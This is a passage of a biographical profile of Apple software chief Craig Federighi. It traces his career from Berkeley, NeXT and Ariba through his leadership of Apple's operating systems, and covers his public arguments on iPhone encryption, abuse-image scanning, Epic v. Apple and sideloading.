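# Craig Federighi: a professional biography of Apple's head of software

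## Who is Craig Federighi, and what did he do before 2009?

Craig Federighi is Apple's senior vice president (SVP) of Software Engineering and a member of its executive team. He runs Apple's operating systems and has led its core AI work since December 2025, including Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's devices since 2011. He reports to John Ternus, who became chief executive on 1 September 2026, as Christoffel reported in *John Ternus just revealed his priorities in first introduction as Apple CEO* (2026).

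The public knows Federighi mainly from the Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), where Apple presents its new software each June. Before 2009, though, nearly all his paid work was on software for businesses. Apple's official biography, *Craig Federighi*, covers those years in a single sentence, which lists NeXT, then Apple, then a decade at Ariba. Federighi gave a much fuller account in *Questionable Advice from One Very Lucky Berkeley Engineer*, a November 2019 lecture to engineering students at the University of California, Berkeley. He warned the students that his memory of his past was hazy, and he is the only source for much of the early detail.

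### Berkeley and Oracle

Federighi started programming at about ten, in an after-school class with Apple II computers. He found the class dull until the last exercise, a tiny program that took the user's age and printed what it would be in ten years. He did chores to pay for a TRS-80 Color Computer, since an Apple cost too much. After the Macintosh came out in 1984, he decided he would one day work for Apple.

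He took both his degrees at Berkeley: a bachelor's in electrical engineering and computer science in 1991 and a master's in computer science in 1993. While he was an undergraduate, in 1988 as he remembers it, Steve Jobs came to the campus. Jobs had co-founded Apple, and after Apple forced him out in 1985 he started NeXT, which the Los Angeles Times' *Bertrand Serlet, often called ‘the father of Mac OS X,’ is leaving* (2011) described as a short-lived computer company. He had just introduced its first machine in San Francisco, and he repeated the presentation for Berkeley. Federighi came away wanting to work for NeXT instead of Apple. (In the lecture he called the event a repeat of the Mac's launch, and a May 2026 profile on AppleInsider says the same. It is evidently a slip, because the machine Jobs showed was the NeXTcube.)

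His first job was at Oracle, the database company. By his own account, he forgot to look for work in his final year and accepted Oracle's offer because its recruiter was persistent. Oracle hired him even though he said he would leave after six months to ski. He spent that winter in Colorado with a NeXT computer, skiing in the mornings and writing code in a cabin in the afternoons, and he counts the results among his more inventive work of the time. Apple's biographies leave Oracle out, but the dean who introduced him at the lecture named it and he mentioned it several times in his answers, so there is no real doubt that he worked there. The dates are uncertain because he gave none.

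Federighi returned to Berkeley for his master's in 1992, after almost staying at his job. His employer had asked what it would take to keep him. He named terms he thought absurd, but the employer agreed, and he felt bound to stay. When classes began, he was sitting unhappily in his cubicle, so he called the university and asked whether he could still come after missing the first few days.

### The video-on-demand paper

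One technical paper by Federighi survives from this period. *A Distributed Hierarchical Storage Manager for a Video-on-Demand System* (Federighi and Rowe, 1994), presented at a conference in San Jose in February 1994, describes a way to let people on a computer network call up any video from a very large library. His co-author, Lawrence Rowe, was in Berkeley's computer science division.

The difficulty was mostly cost, which they illustrated with their own department. It taught 30 courses a semester, each with three hours of lectures a week for 15 weeks, for a total of 1,350 hours. An hour of compressed video at VHS quality took up about 1 gigabyte, and in 1993 a gigabyte of magnetic disk cost about $1,000. Storing a semester of the department's lectures would therefore have required about $1.35 million worth of disks.

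Tape was far cheaper. A tape jukebox, in which a robot arm moves cartridges in and out of a few drives, could hold 10 terabytes, or about seven such semesters. But it took 30 to 90 seconds to find a given spot, compared with a hundredth of a second for a disk, and each of its drives (typically four at most) could play to only one viewer at a time. Sending video over long distances was also a problem. Good video needed a steady rate of about 2 megabits (250 kilobytes) a second, but Internet speeds measured from Berkeley were between 10 and 100 kilobytes a second. Federighi and Rowe had seen much better speeds on a link to San Diego, but users could not rely on getting them.

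Federighi and Rowe's design stores every video in a tape archive but plays videos only from ordinary disk servers on the viewers' local network, which hold copies of whatever people are likely to watch. When a viewer searches the catalogue and picks a video, the software looks for a copy on the nearby servers. If it finds one, playback starts at once. Otherwise, the viewer can ask the archive to send a copy and wait for it to arrive. Federighi and Rowe compared the arrangement to renting a film, with the archive as the shop, the catalogue as the boxes on its shelves, and the local server as the video recorder at home.

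Keeping copies of popular data on fast storage was an established technique, and so was using disks to hold copies of data kept on tape. The design added several sets of copies spread over a network, with more careful rules for choosing them. These choices mattered because if a server deleted a film that somebody then wanted, fetching it back could take an hour. Most computer caches, which hold copies of data from slower memory, must decide instantly what to discard, so they use crude rules such as dropping whatever has gone unused the longest. A video server makes few such choices and has plenty of time for each, so Federighi and Rowe let viewers state their plans. A viewer could ask for "E.T." at eight that evening, or a lecturer could have every video about a subject ready for the fourth and fifth weeks of term. The server would then fetch those videos during quiet hours.

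Advance notice also helped the archive. Suppose one viewer wants the fourth item on a tape and then the third, while another wants the second item on that tape and something on a different one. Handling these requests in order of arrival means rewinding and swapping tapes. If the archive has all the requests in advance, it can read items two, three and four in one pass and change tapes once.

The scheme depends on viewers being predictable. The paper acknowledges that if requests are scattered across the library, most of them go to tape and the benefit disappears. It argues that the scheme should work because a few films are popular at any time, a lecturer knows next week's syllabus, and nobody edits a finished film, so the copies always match the original.

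### NeXT and the Enterprise Objects Framework

In 1994, video-on-demand looked like a promising business. Time Warner and Silicon Graphics were preparing a trial in Orlando with 250 titles, and Oracle had a large, well-funded project of its own. Federighi had already done research in the field and could have joined Oracle's project. His other option was NeXT, which had stopped making computers and had few buyers for its software. Its interviewers told him that he was overpaid. His father advised him to list the points for and against each choice. The list favoured Oracle, but he took a large pay cut to join NeXT because he wanted to work with the people he had met there.

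The evidence that Federighi joined NeXT in 1994 is fairly strong. In January 2025 he testified in London in a case about Apple's App Store, and the Competition Appeal Tribunal published an uncorrected transcript, *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025). When counsel suggested that he had first worked at Apple from 1997 to 1999, he replied, "Sort of 1994," because he had joined NeXT then and Apple counts his employment from that date. AppleInsider's *How Craig Federighi & Dan Riccio were selected to leadership roles*, published the week of his 2012 promotion, also gives 1994 as the year he joined NeXT.

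NeXT soon put him in charge of the Enterprise Objects Framework (EOF), by then one of its most important products. Wil Shipley, an outside developer who worked closely with NeXT, recalled that this took about a month, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Betrand Serlet and Craig Federighi* (2011), though he admitted to being notoriously bad with dates.

EOF dealt with a mismatch between how databases and programs organize data. A company's database keeps its records in tables, and one row of a customer table might contain the number 17, the name Rosa Lim and the city Oakland. A program in the style that NeXT promoted works with objects, which combine data with the operations that apply to it. To change Lim's city without EOF, a programmer had to write a query in the database's language, copy the result into the program, change it, and write a second command to save it. With EOF, the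 programmer described once how tables correspond to kinds of object and columns to their properties. The program could then fetch customer 17 as an object, set its city to "Berkeley" and save it, and EOF would generate the database commands. Links between tables worked the same way. The program could get a list of order objects from the customer object, so the programmer did not have to match up customer numbers by hand.

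Federighi is a named inventor on three patents related to this work. Going by their titles, one covers linking what is on the screen to the objects behind it, so that a text box showing Lim's city stays correct when the city changes. Another covers tracking edits across a web of linked objects, and the third covers distributing objects and keeping them synchronised.

Federighi's own part in the engineering is hard to separate from his team's. As for his work as a manager, Shipley told AppleInsider that the EOF engineers were brilliant but "kind of lone wolves", and that Federighi drew their ideas together and questioned outside developers closely about what they needed. This is one admirer's memory from many years later, but it agrees with what Federighi told the Berkeley students when one of them asked how he had risen so far. He said he had never set out to manage anybody. He had worried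 about whatever problems the project had, including those outside his own part of it, and others responded by asking him to run the team, and later several teams.

### Apple, 1997 to 1999

In December 1996 Apple agreed to buy NeXT, mainly for its operating system. The deal brought Jobs back to Apple, along with NeXT's engineers, including Federighi. eWeek described OpenStep, NeXT's set of tools for building programs, as the foundation of Mac OS X. The iPhone's operating system later developed from the same software.

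EOF did less well. By then it was used mainly in WebObjects, a NeXT product for building websites that draw on a company's database. An online shop built with WebObjects could fetch product and customer data as objects and use them to make web pages. Dell sold made-to-order PCs through such a site. After Apple bought NeXT, many corporate customers did not want to depend on Apple, and AppleInsider reports that Dell abandoned its working site and started again with Microsoft. Apple dropped EOF from the operating system that became Mac OS X and kept it only as a part of WebObjects. In 2001 Apple moved WebObjects, including EOF, to Java, a programming language then popular for business systems.

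Some of EOF's ideas later returned to the Mac. Bertrand Serlet, who headed Mac OS X development, kept asking developers what they missed about EOF, and Apple then wrote a new framework, Core Data, which appeared in Mac OS X 10.4 and later on the iPhone. It let programs store objects in a similar way but didn't require a corporate database. Federighi was working elsewhere by then.

According to AppleInsider's 2026 profile, he was a director of engineering when he left Apple in 1999. Shipley guessed that Federighi left because the Java version ruined the product he had built, but said he did not claim to know. That version came out two years after Federighi left, which makes the guess less likely. The plan may already have been known inside Apple in 1999, but Shipley offered no evidence of that. Federighi mentioned no quarrel and said he left because he wanted to be part of the boom in business-to-business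 web commerce.

### Ariba

Ariba was three years old and sold web-based procurement software, which a large company's staff use to order goods and services from suppliers. Like his previous work, it put a web page in front of a company's records. Ariba went public the year he arrived and was soon worth $6 billion, then $40 billion a year later. Federighi stayed after the crash of 2001, when the company was worth about $1.5 billion, and its value remained near that level for the rest of the decade.

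Federighi's posts at Ariba are well documented, except for their exact dates. In the press release on his promotion to senior vice president, Apple (2012) names two of them, vice president of Internet Services and chief technology officer, and says he spent a decade at Ariba. AppleInsider lists them in the same order and adds that he was an executive vice president while chief technology officer. In that role he worked on the software's overall architecture, interface design and product direction, still wrote a good deal of code, and gave the demonstrations. He told the Berkeley audience that he had been shy as a student, and that he suspected his years as a disc jockey on his high school's 10-watt radio station had made public speaking easier.

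He then gave up executive work and spent about two years as an engineer with no team to manage, under the title of user interface technology evangelist. He worked on open-source software, including AribaWeb, a framework for building web applications. He explained that he missed finishing things, because a day of high-level leadership rarely produces a result as clear as a program that works or doesn't. When asked at Berkeley which part of software engineering he liked best, he chose languages, frameworks and tools that make programming less tedious, a description that fits both EOF and AribaWeb.

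When Apple rehired him in 2009 to lead Mac OS X engineering, he had been away for ten years and had most recently been writing code. He was not at Apple when the iPhone launched in 2007 or when the App Store opened in July 2008. He agreed before the Competition Appeal Tribunal that he had taken no part in Apple's original decision to block iPhone apps from outside the App Store, and had heard about it only afterwards.

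## How did he come to run all of Apple's operating systems, and how has he run them?

Federighi rejoined Apple in 2009, working for Bertrand Serlet, a colleague from NeXT who was by then senior vice president in charge of Mac software. AppleInsider describes his job as a vice presidency. In three announcements between March 2011 and October 2012, Apple put Federighi in charge of both Mac and iPhone software.

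On 23 March 2011, Apple announced that Serlet was leaving to focus, in his words, "less on products and more on science" (Apple, 2011). Federighi took over Serlet's duties and began reporting to Steve Jobs, but remained vice president of Mac Software Engineering. He had already managed the Mac OS group for two years, so his daily work probably changed less than his standing did. The Los Angeles Times reported that he would also become a senior vice president, as Serlet had been, but Apple's announcement did not mention that promotion, which came 17 months later.

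On 27 August 2012, Apple promoted him to senior vice president of Mac Software Engineering (Apple, 2012). He joined the executive team and reported to Tim Cook, who had succeeded Jobs a year earlier. He was responsible for the Mac's operating system and for Apple's "common operating system engineering teams", a phrase the company did not explain. The iPhone's system, iOS, shares the Mac's inner layers, so he was presumably already responsible for some of the code in every iPhone. Scott Forstall, another NeXT veteran, who had led the team that wrote the original iPhone software, was responsible for the rest of iOS.

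On 29 October 2012, Apple (2012) announced that Forstall would leave the following year and that Federighi would lead both iOS and OS X, as the Mac's system was then called. Apple later dropped "Mac" from his title.

### Why Forstall left

Forstall's last major release, iOS 6, came out on 19 September 2012 and replaced Google's maps with Apple's own. The new maps had so many errors that Cook published an apology nine days later. In *Inside Apple's major shakeup*, published on the day of the October announcement, Lashinsky (2012) wrote that he had heard Forstall refused to sign the apology, which made his departure certain. Forstall was the "directly responsible individual" for Maps, Apple's term for the one person who answers for a project. Lashinsky also reported rumors that Forstall did not get along with Jony Ive, Apple's head of design.

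The Wall Street Journal gave the same account of the letter. According to the Associated Press (2012), it reported that Apple asked Forstall to resign and that the refusal was only the latest of his clashes with other executives. iMore's *Multitude of reports allege SVP of iOS, Scott Forstall, was asked to leave Apple* quotes a New York Times passage that also described tension building for some time. Cook never publicly confirmed any of this. When an interviewer asked him that December what had been wrong, he spoke of his "deep belief that collaboration is essential" (excerpted in Mangalindan, 2012, *Today in Tech*).

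The story about the letter comes from unnamed sources, though several newsrooms reported it. It is also broadly consistent with Cook's explanation. Maps probably triggered Forstall's departure, and his relations with his colleagues were the longer-standing reason.

Apple split up Forstall's job. Federighi got iOS, Ive got human interface (the look and behaviour of the software) across the whole company, and Eddy Cue, who ran Apple's online services, got Maps and Siri. Bob Mansfield got a new group of wireless and semiconductor teams. Lashinsky counted him among those who took over parts of Forstall's job, though Apple's announcement did not connect those teams with Forstall. Federighi was responsible for building the iPhone's software, but Ive decided how it looked, so Federighi had less control over it than Forstall had.

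Apple promoted Federighi to senior vice president in August, giving him a seat on the executive team more than three weeks before iOS 6 appeared. The failure of Maps then led Apple to put him in charge of iOS in October. Many accounts wrongly combine the two announcements. MacDailyNews' *New iPhone brings iOS 7, putting Apple's Craig Federighi in the spotlight* (2013), for example, quotes a Forbes article's claim that Apple promoted him to senior vice president after his predecessor botched Maps.

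### iOS 7 and the 2013 portrait

His first large job was to rebuild the iPhone's interface in less than a year. Forstall's iOS imitated real objects throughout, with a games app, for example, that looked like a felt-covered card table. iOS 7 replaced nearly all of these imitations with plain type, thin icons and translucent layers. It also added Control Center, a panel of common settings, and AirDrop, for sending files to a nearby device. Apple presented iOS 7 on 10 June 2013 as the most significant iOS update since the first iPhone (Apple, 2013) and released it that September.

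Liedtke (2013), in *iOS 7*, reported for the Associated Press that Ive drove the redesign. Federighi got it built. According to MacStories' *USA Today Interviews Jony Ive and Craig Federighi*, the teams began work in November 2012, within weeks of the reorganisation. Federighi also gave a technical reason for the redesign's timing. He called the result the first interface designed after the Retina display, Apple's name for screens whose pixels are too small to see. Sharper screens and much faster graphics chips gave the designers tools they had lacked in 2007.

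Federighi and Ive also had to bring together people who had never worked with each other, Federighi explained in an interview summarised in MacRumors' *Jony Ive and Craig Federighi Talk Collaboration in Full Businessweek Interview*. In The Loop's *Complete Jonathan Ive, Craig Federighi Businessweek interview* (2013), he said they made prototypes and checked how each one felt in the hand.

The Wall Street Journal published the best outside description of Federighi as a manager in the week Apple announced iOS 7. The blogger mobitoby reposted the profile in *Apples Rising Star Craig Federighi*. The newspaper's sources, nearly all unnamed, compared him to Cook because both preferred to get agreement before deciding. Forstall, like Jobs, had been more confrontational. One person who knew Federighi and Forstall considered them equally bright but found Federighi "more compatible with Tim".

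When Federighi took over iOS, he told the Mac and iPhone teams that he would take his time deciding how to combine them. He kept some functions separate even where they overlapped. Some people close to the company said that decisions took longer than they had under Forstall because he spent more time building consensus. Employees still called him instrumental in pulling iOS 7 together and getting the developers' version out, though they noted that parts of it were under way before he arrived. They also said he answered email quickly and tended to turn down social invitations because he had work to do.

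Apple declined to make Federighi available for the profile, and he had been in the job for only eight months. Still, the profile matches Wil Shipley's memory of him at NeXT.

### Swift

In June 2014 Apple introduced Swift, a programming language meant to succeed Objective-C, which had come to Apple with NeXT. The two languages handle missing values differently. Suppose a program looks up a customer's phone number and the customer has none. In Objective-C, a request sent to a missing object usually does nothing and the program carries on, so the mistake may only become apparent much later, in an unrelated part of the program. In Swift, the programmer has to mark the number as possibly absent. The compiler, which turns code into a working program, then rejects any code that uses the number without allowing for its absence. Developers could use both languages in one app, so they could convert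 old programs a piece at a time.

Chris Lattner, an Apple engineer, has written that he began Swift in July 2010, with only a few people aware of it, and that it became a major focus for Apple's developer tools group in July 2013. Federighi ran all of software engineering by then, so his part was most likely to give the project people and a launch date. He was more visibly involved in making Swift open source, which he promised in June 2015. That December, Apple published the code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, along with a version for Linux, the system on which most web servers run. Federighi said then that he expected people to be programming in Swift for decades.

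### iPadOS and Catalyst

Until 2019 the iPad ran iOS, like the iPhone. That June Apple gave its tablet software its own name, iPadOS, and added features that made little sense on a phone, such as showing two windows from the same app side by side, opening files on USB drives, and loading the desktop versions of websites. The two devices still shared most of their underlying code. With the new name, Apple was mainly committing to develop the iPad's interface separately.

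In the same month, Apple opened Catalyst, its technology for bringing iPad apps to the Mac, to outside developers. iPhone and iPad apps draw their buttons, lists and menus with a framework called UIKit, while traditional Mac apps use AppKit, an older framework descended from NeXT's software. A company with an iPad app therefore had to rewrite most of its interface to sell it on the Mac, and many never did. Catalyst brought UIKit to the Mac, so a developer could tick a box to produce a Mac version of an iPad app, then adapt it for a mouse, a menu bar and resizable windows.

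Apple had tried the method on four of its own apps in 2018, including News and Voice Memos, and Mac users complained that they felt like enlarged phone apps. Federighi told CNET in 2019 that most of the faults came from Apple's design decisions, not the technology. That is a fair defence of Catalyst, though it moves the blame to another part of Apple. It also leaves out that developers have less reason to do the remaining work once they can get an app running by ticking a box.

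### The Mac's change of processor

In June 2020 Apple announced that it would switch the Mac from Intel's processors to its own, which belonged to the same family as the iPhone's. The first such Macs went on sale that November. The chips came from Johny Srouji's hardware group, and nothing public shows who first argued for the change. Federighi's organisation had to make sure that customers' programs still ran.

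A program compiled for an Intel chip contains instructions that Apple's chip cannot run. Apple offered developers a format that packs the Intel and Apple versions of a program into one file, so that each Mac runs the version for its chip. For programs that nobody had updated, Apple wrote Rosetta 2, which translates Intel instructions into Apple's. It does most of the translation once, before the program first runs, and saves the result, which is much faster than translating each instruction every time. Some programs, such as web browsers, generate new instructions while they run, and Rosetta translates those immediately.

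The new Macs could also run many iPhone and iPad apps unchanged, but they could no longer start up in the Intel version of Windows, which some owners had relied on. Federighi said Microsoft would have to decide whether to license a version that would work on the new machines.

The outcome of this decision is the least disputed of those described here. But it depended on both hardware and software teams, so it is weak evidence about Federighi individually.

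### The 2025 redesign and the iPad

In June 2025 Apple announced another new look, this time for all its systems at once. Liquid Glass makes buttons and toolbars look like clear glass that bends and reflects what is behind them. Many users of the test versions found text hard to read against a busy background. Apple adjusted the transparency before the September release, and in November it added a setting to make the design more opaque.

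As with iOS 7, the design came from outside Federighi's group. Alan Dye led the interface designers, who had reported to Apple's chief operating officer, Jeff Williams, since Ive's departure in 2019. Federighi's engineers had to make the effects run smoothly on several years' worth of devices.

The 2025 iPad software drew more argument about his judgement. It added freely resizable windows, a menu bar, and the Mac's coloured buttons for closing and enlarging a window. Owners had asked for years why Apple did not put macOS on the iPad, particularly as expensive iPads had used the same processors as Macs since 2021.

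In an interview that June, Federighi told Ars Technica that windows had taken so long to come to the iPad because people expect something under their finger to move at once, and early iPads could not respond that quickly with many windows open. He made a more general argument to Federico Viticci of MacStories, saying that a device should be good at its own job. He compared a merged product to a spork, which works poorly as both a spoon and a fork.

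The speed explanation covers the early years but does little to justify waiting until 2025, when the iPad's chips had been fast enough for some time. Apple had offered a more limited system of overlapping windows in 2022, at first only on its more powerful iPads. The spork argument does not depend on speed. Mac menus and controls are small because a mouse pointer is precise, and they would be awkward to use with a fingertip. Critics can reply that many iPads are mostly used with a keyboard and trackpad, and that Apple could offer macOS only when those are attached. Federighi's position is weaker for people who already use an iPad as a laptop than for those who mainly touch the screen.

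### The dispute over software quality

The most persistent criticism of Federighi's tenure is that Apple's software has become less reliable. In February 2016 Walt Mossberg, a veteran technology columnist who had often praised Apple, wrote in The Verge that its core apps had been gradually getting worse. Others blamed the yearly release schedule, which Apple had adopted for the Mac in 2012, as it had for the iPhone. Engineers had to release a new version of everything each autumn, whether or not it was ready.

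Federighi and Cue replied within days on a podcast hosted by John Gruber, who writes about Apple. Federighi said that core software had improved significantly over the previous five years, but that people's expectations rose each year and methods that had been good enough soon fell short. Cue later told Fast Company that the Maps failure had changed how Apple developed software and was the reason the public could now test iOS before release.

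Both sides could have been right. A system may crash less often than it used to and still annoy people more, because it has more features and they use it for more of the day. Apple has the crash reports that could show whether crashes became less frequent, but it has not published enough of them for outsiders to check.

Events over the next two years weakened the defence. In November 2017 a developer disclosed a flaw in the latest Mac system that let anyone at the keyboard gain full control by typing "root" as the user name and leaving the password blank. Apple fixed it within a day and apologised. In January 2018 Axios reported that Federighi had told his staff he was postponing some iPhone features until 2019 so that they could work on reliability. The resulting iOS 12 was faster on old phones and generally well received.

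iOS 13, released in September 2019, undid much of that goodwill. Apps crashed or closed in the background, and some phones lost their mobile signal. Apple issued a string of corrections over the following two months.

That November, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported the cause and the remedy, citing people familiar with the matter. Apple's engineers combine their work into a daily test version of the whole system, called a build. Teams had been adding features at very different stages of completion, and one broken feature could make the build almost unusable. Testers could then go days without a phone that worked well enough to test anything else, and they could not tell which change had caused which fault.

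Federighi and his deputies told their staff that test builds would now have unfinished or faulty features switched off by default, and that testers could turn on each one from an internal menu called Flags. Suppose a new photo editor makes the phone freeze. Under the old practice, this would happen to everyone who installed that day's build. With the switch, it happens only to the people testing the editor, and if turning it off stops the freezing, they know the editor is the cause.

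Apple also scored the quality of its releases internally, from 1 to 100. Bloomberg reported that faulty releases scored in the low 60s and stable ones above 80, and that iOS 13 scored lower than iOS 12. This supports the critics about iOS 13 and means managers had a warning in their own figures.

The new rule dealt with a specific failure in testing, but it did not reduce the number of features due each year. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that Apple had stopped work on new features for a week to fix bugs in the next year's systems, and two years later it reported that quality would be a priority for iOS 27. These episodes can count in Federighi's favour, as evidence that he will delay features to fix bugs, but they also suggest that the yearly schedule keeps producing the same problem.

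In November 2026 Bloomberg reported a change to Apple's development schedule. The company normally divides a year's work on its systems into three stages, each with four weeks for writing features and four for "convergence", when engineers fit the features together. According to *Apple's iOS 28 Development Gets an Early Shake-Up* (Blake, 2026), engineers had six weeks for development and experiment and two for integration in the first stage of iOS 28. The iPad and Mac systems reportedly followed the same plan.

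*Apple CEO Ternus adjusts iOS 28, macOS 28 development timelines* (MacDailyNews, 2026) reports that employees welcomed the extra time to try ideas before committing to them, and credits the change to the new chief executive. How much of the change was Federighi's idea is unknown. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple stellt angeblich Entwicklung von iOS 28 um*, adds that much better AI coding agents, which write and revise code with little supervision, apparently made the change possible.

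Halving the time for integration looks risky because the trouble with iOS 13 began when half-finished work was combined. The switches introduced in 2019 should lower that risk, since a team can leave a late feature off without spoiling the build for everyone else. Apple has not confirmed the new schedule. Blake points out that the report covers only the first stage and does not show that Apple will do less testing overall. The second stage was due to start on 9 November, when managers would begin deciding which features to ship. Users can judge the results from about June 2027, when Apple is expected to release the first public test versions.

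## What has he presented and argued in public for Apple?

Federighi first appeared at WWDC in June 2009, soon after he returned to Apple, when he helped Bertrand Serlet demonstrate Snow Leopard, a new Mac operating system. He showed its successor, Lion, the next year. By 2015 he was hosting most of the two-hour keynote, according to AppleInsider, and he has introduced Apple's operating systems at WWDC ever since. He has also argued for Apple in a newspaper, in court and at a conference in Lisbon, nearly always about security.

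### On stage and on film

In a typical live segment, Federighi demonstrated new features on a device while the audience watched its screen enlarged behind him. He usually connected the features with an invented story, such as organising an office karaoke party or a camping trip, which gave him a reason to use messages, calendars and maps.

Federighi repeated some jokes in Apple's keynotes every year. Apple has named its Mac operating systems after places in California since 2013, and he would say that its "crack product marketing team" had found the latest name while wandering the state in a Volkswagen minibus. His thick grey hair earned him the nickname "Hair Force One", which he used in the keynotes himself.

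Apple replaced its live keynote with a film in 2020 because of the pandemic, and kept the format afterwards. Federighi's jokes then grew into stunts, as he ran in slow motion with his fingers through his hair in 2022, played a triple-necked guitar in 2023, joined a skydiving sketch in 2024 and drove a Formula One car around the roof of Apple's headquarters in 2025. A clip from November 2020, in which he woke a MacBook from sleep to romantic effect, spread widely online as a joke.

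A filmed demonstration is weaker evidence that a feature works than a live one, because it can be shot again if the feature fails. Federighi's best-known live failure came in September 2017, when he introduced Face ID, which unlocks the iPhone X by recognising its owner's face. When he lifted the phone, a passcode prompt appeared. He tried again with the same result, then switched to a spare, which unlocked.

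Apple said that employees had handled the first phone before the show without noticing that it was trying to recognise them. After several failures it required a passcode, as Apple had designed it to. The on-screen message, which said that a passcode was needed to enable Face ID, fits that account. If so, Face ID had correctly rejected the employees' faces, and the mistake was in preparing the demonstration.

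### The locked iPhone

In December 2015 a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI could not unlock an iPhone that one of them had used, because the phone limited how often anyone could guess the passcode. In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would remove those limits, and Apple fought the order.

Federighi put Apple's case in The Washington Post that March. He argued that the software would return iPhone security to 2013 standards and help criminals as well as the government (Brueck, 2016, *Apple VP*). He wrote that the danger went beyond credit card numbers to power grids and transport hubs, since an attack on a large network might start with one person's phone. He added that law enforcement had admitted wanting to use the software on many iPhones.

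MIT Technology Review's *Apple to FBI* (2016) pointed out that the tool would work only for someone holding the phone. A criminal who broke into Apple's network could do far more harm by sending a malicious update to millions of phones, or by copying iCloud data, which Apple then stored in a form it could read. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher who supported Apple against the FBI, advised iPhone owners to turn off iCloud for that reason.

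This objection weakens the warning about power grids more than it weakens the basic argument. A thief would have to steal the tool and then the right engineer's phone. But if police forces regularly sent phones to Apple to be unlocked, the company would have to keep the tool ready and guard it for years, and other governments could demand the same service.

No court settled the question. The day before the 22 March hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered another way to get into the phone. A week later it said it had succeeded and no longer needed Apple's help. Federighi kept to his position, saying in 2018 that weakening security "makes no sense" when customers rely on Apple's products to protect their personal information.

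### The plan to detect abuse images

In August 2021 Apple announced two child-safety tools together. One would help parents monitor sexual images that their children sent or received in Messages. The other would search for known images of child sexual abuse among photos being uploaded to iCloud, and caused most of the dispute that followed.

Child-protection groups keep databases of such images. Apple planned to convert each image into a hash, a number that acts as a fingerprint, and to store the list of hashes on every iPhone. Before uploading a photo, the phone would calculate the photo's hash and compare it with the list. Apple's staff could examine the matching pictures and report the account only after about 30 matches.

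Federighi defended the plan a week later in an interview with The Wall Street Journal. He said people had "widely misunderstood" it and that it did nothing if the owner had iCloud Photos switched off (Mayo, 2021, *Apple SVP Craig Federighi responds to confusion*). He also conceded that Apple had stumbled in announcing the tools and stressed that outsiders could audit the system, according to the Journal's report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Craig Federighi Tries to Clarify Apple’s Upcoming Child Safety Features*. Apple also promised that week not to rely on a single government-affiliated database, according to IAPP's summary, *Apple executive acknowledges privacy concerns around CSAM initiative*. This would make it harder for one government to slip other pictures onto the list.

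Many critics understood the plan well and still opposed it. The security expert Schneier (2021) called it a backdoor in *Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that people control who sees their data only if it is encrypted throughout and nothing on the device scans it. The group delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures.

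The central worry was who would control the list. A government could order Apple to add pictures from a protest, for example, and the phone would search for them in the same way. Federighi's safeguards dealt with false matches and secret additions, but offered much less protection against a country that openly passed a law requiring a longer list.

Apple paused the plan that September and cancelled it in December 2022. IAPP's *Apple to expand encryption in its cloud backups, halts CSAM rollout* (2022) reported both the cancellation and stronger iCloud encryption that prevents even Apple from reading users' backups and photos. The encryption addressed much of MIT Technology Review's 2016 complaint, though only for people who turn it on.

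In 2023, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained Apple's pullback from photo-scanning more fully in a letter to a child-safety group, which TidBITS covered in *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). He wrote that scanning would give data thieves new openings and that searching for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance. Apple had adopted its critics' main argument two years after Federighi said the safeguards were sufficient.

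Apple has since been sued for failing to limit the spread of abuse images on iCloud. In July 2026 a federal judge in California permanently dismissed a case brought by two people under the names Amy and Jessica, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). She found that no law requires companies to search for such images and said it was up to lawmakers to change that. Douglas (2026) reported in *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* that a similar suit by West Virginia will continue in that state's courts.

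### Mac malware and Epic v. Apple

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 because it wanted to run its own app store on the iPhone. Federighi testified on 19 May 2021 (AppleInsider's 2026 profile misdates this to 2027). The Mac was an awkward example for Apple because Mac owners can install programs from anywhere, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked him why the iPhone could not have several stores too.

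He answered that criminals regularly exploited this freedom on the Mac and that the Mac did not meet the iPhone's standard of protection, 9to5Mac reported. He said Apple had "a level of malware on the Mac that we don't find acceptable". He argued that the iPhone would fare dramatically worse with the Mac's methods because there were so many more devices to attack. Engadget's *Apple exec Craig Federighi calls the state of Mac malware 'not acceptable'* (2021) also quotes a reporter's note that he called the Mac safe "if operated correctly", like a car.

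In her September ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021), Gonzalez Rogers found Federighi's testimony credible on social engineering, which means tricking people into giving a program access. A fake dating app could ask for someone's photos, then encrypt them and demand a ransom. The operating system cannot prevent this, because the user has agreed to give access. A human reviewer might notice that an app does not match its description, or that a noughts-and-crosses game requests camera access. She concluded that selling apps through one store did improve security, mainly because review can catch such attacks.

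The judge gave Federighi's comparison with the Mac "little weight". Before the trial, he had testified that he had no data comparing malware rates on the iPhone with those for Mac apps that Apple had checked. At the trial, he acknowledged that Apple had tools for collecting malware data only on the Mac. Apple had also consistently described the Mac as safe before the lawsuit. She thought this suggested that he was "stretching the truth for the sake of the argument".

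The one firm number in his evidence was that 110 instances of malware got through notarization, the automatic scan Apple offers for Mac programs sold outside its store, in 2020. Gonzalez Rogers replied that this showed the limits of automatic scanning. Apple could add human review and still let developers distribute the approved app themselves, and Federighi had confirmed that it could return a reviewed app to its developer to distribute. Apple had left the same possibility open in its early iPhone documents. She also considered a model in which Apple would approve other stores instead of individual apps.

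Apple still won on the federal and state antitrust claims. It lost on its rules against telling customers about other ways to pay, and the judge ordered it to stop enforcing them, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Takeaways From the Trial Court's Decision in Epic v. Apple* (2021) explains. The courts later held Apple in contempt over that order, and Apple (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the finding. That dispute is about payments and has little to do with Federighi's testimony.

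### Sideloading and European law

Less than two months after the ruling, Federighi spoke at the Web Summit in Lisbon. The European Union was drafting the Digital Markets Act, which would require Apple to allow sideloading, or installing apps from outside its store. Apple was sending senior executives to Europe to build public opposition, according to TechCentral's *Apple’s Federighi rails against app side-loading* (2021).

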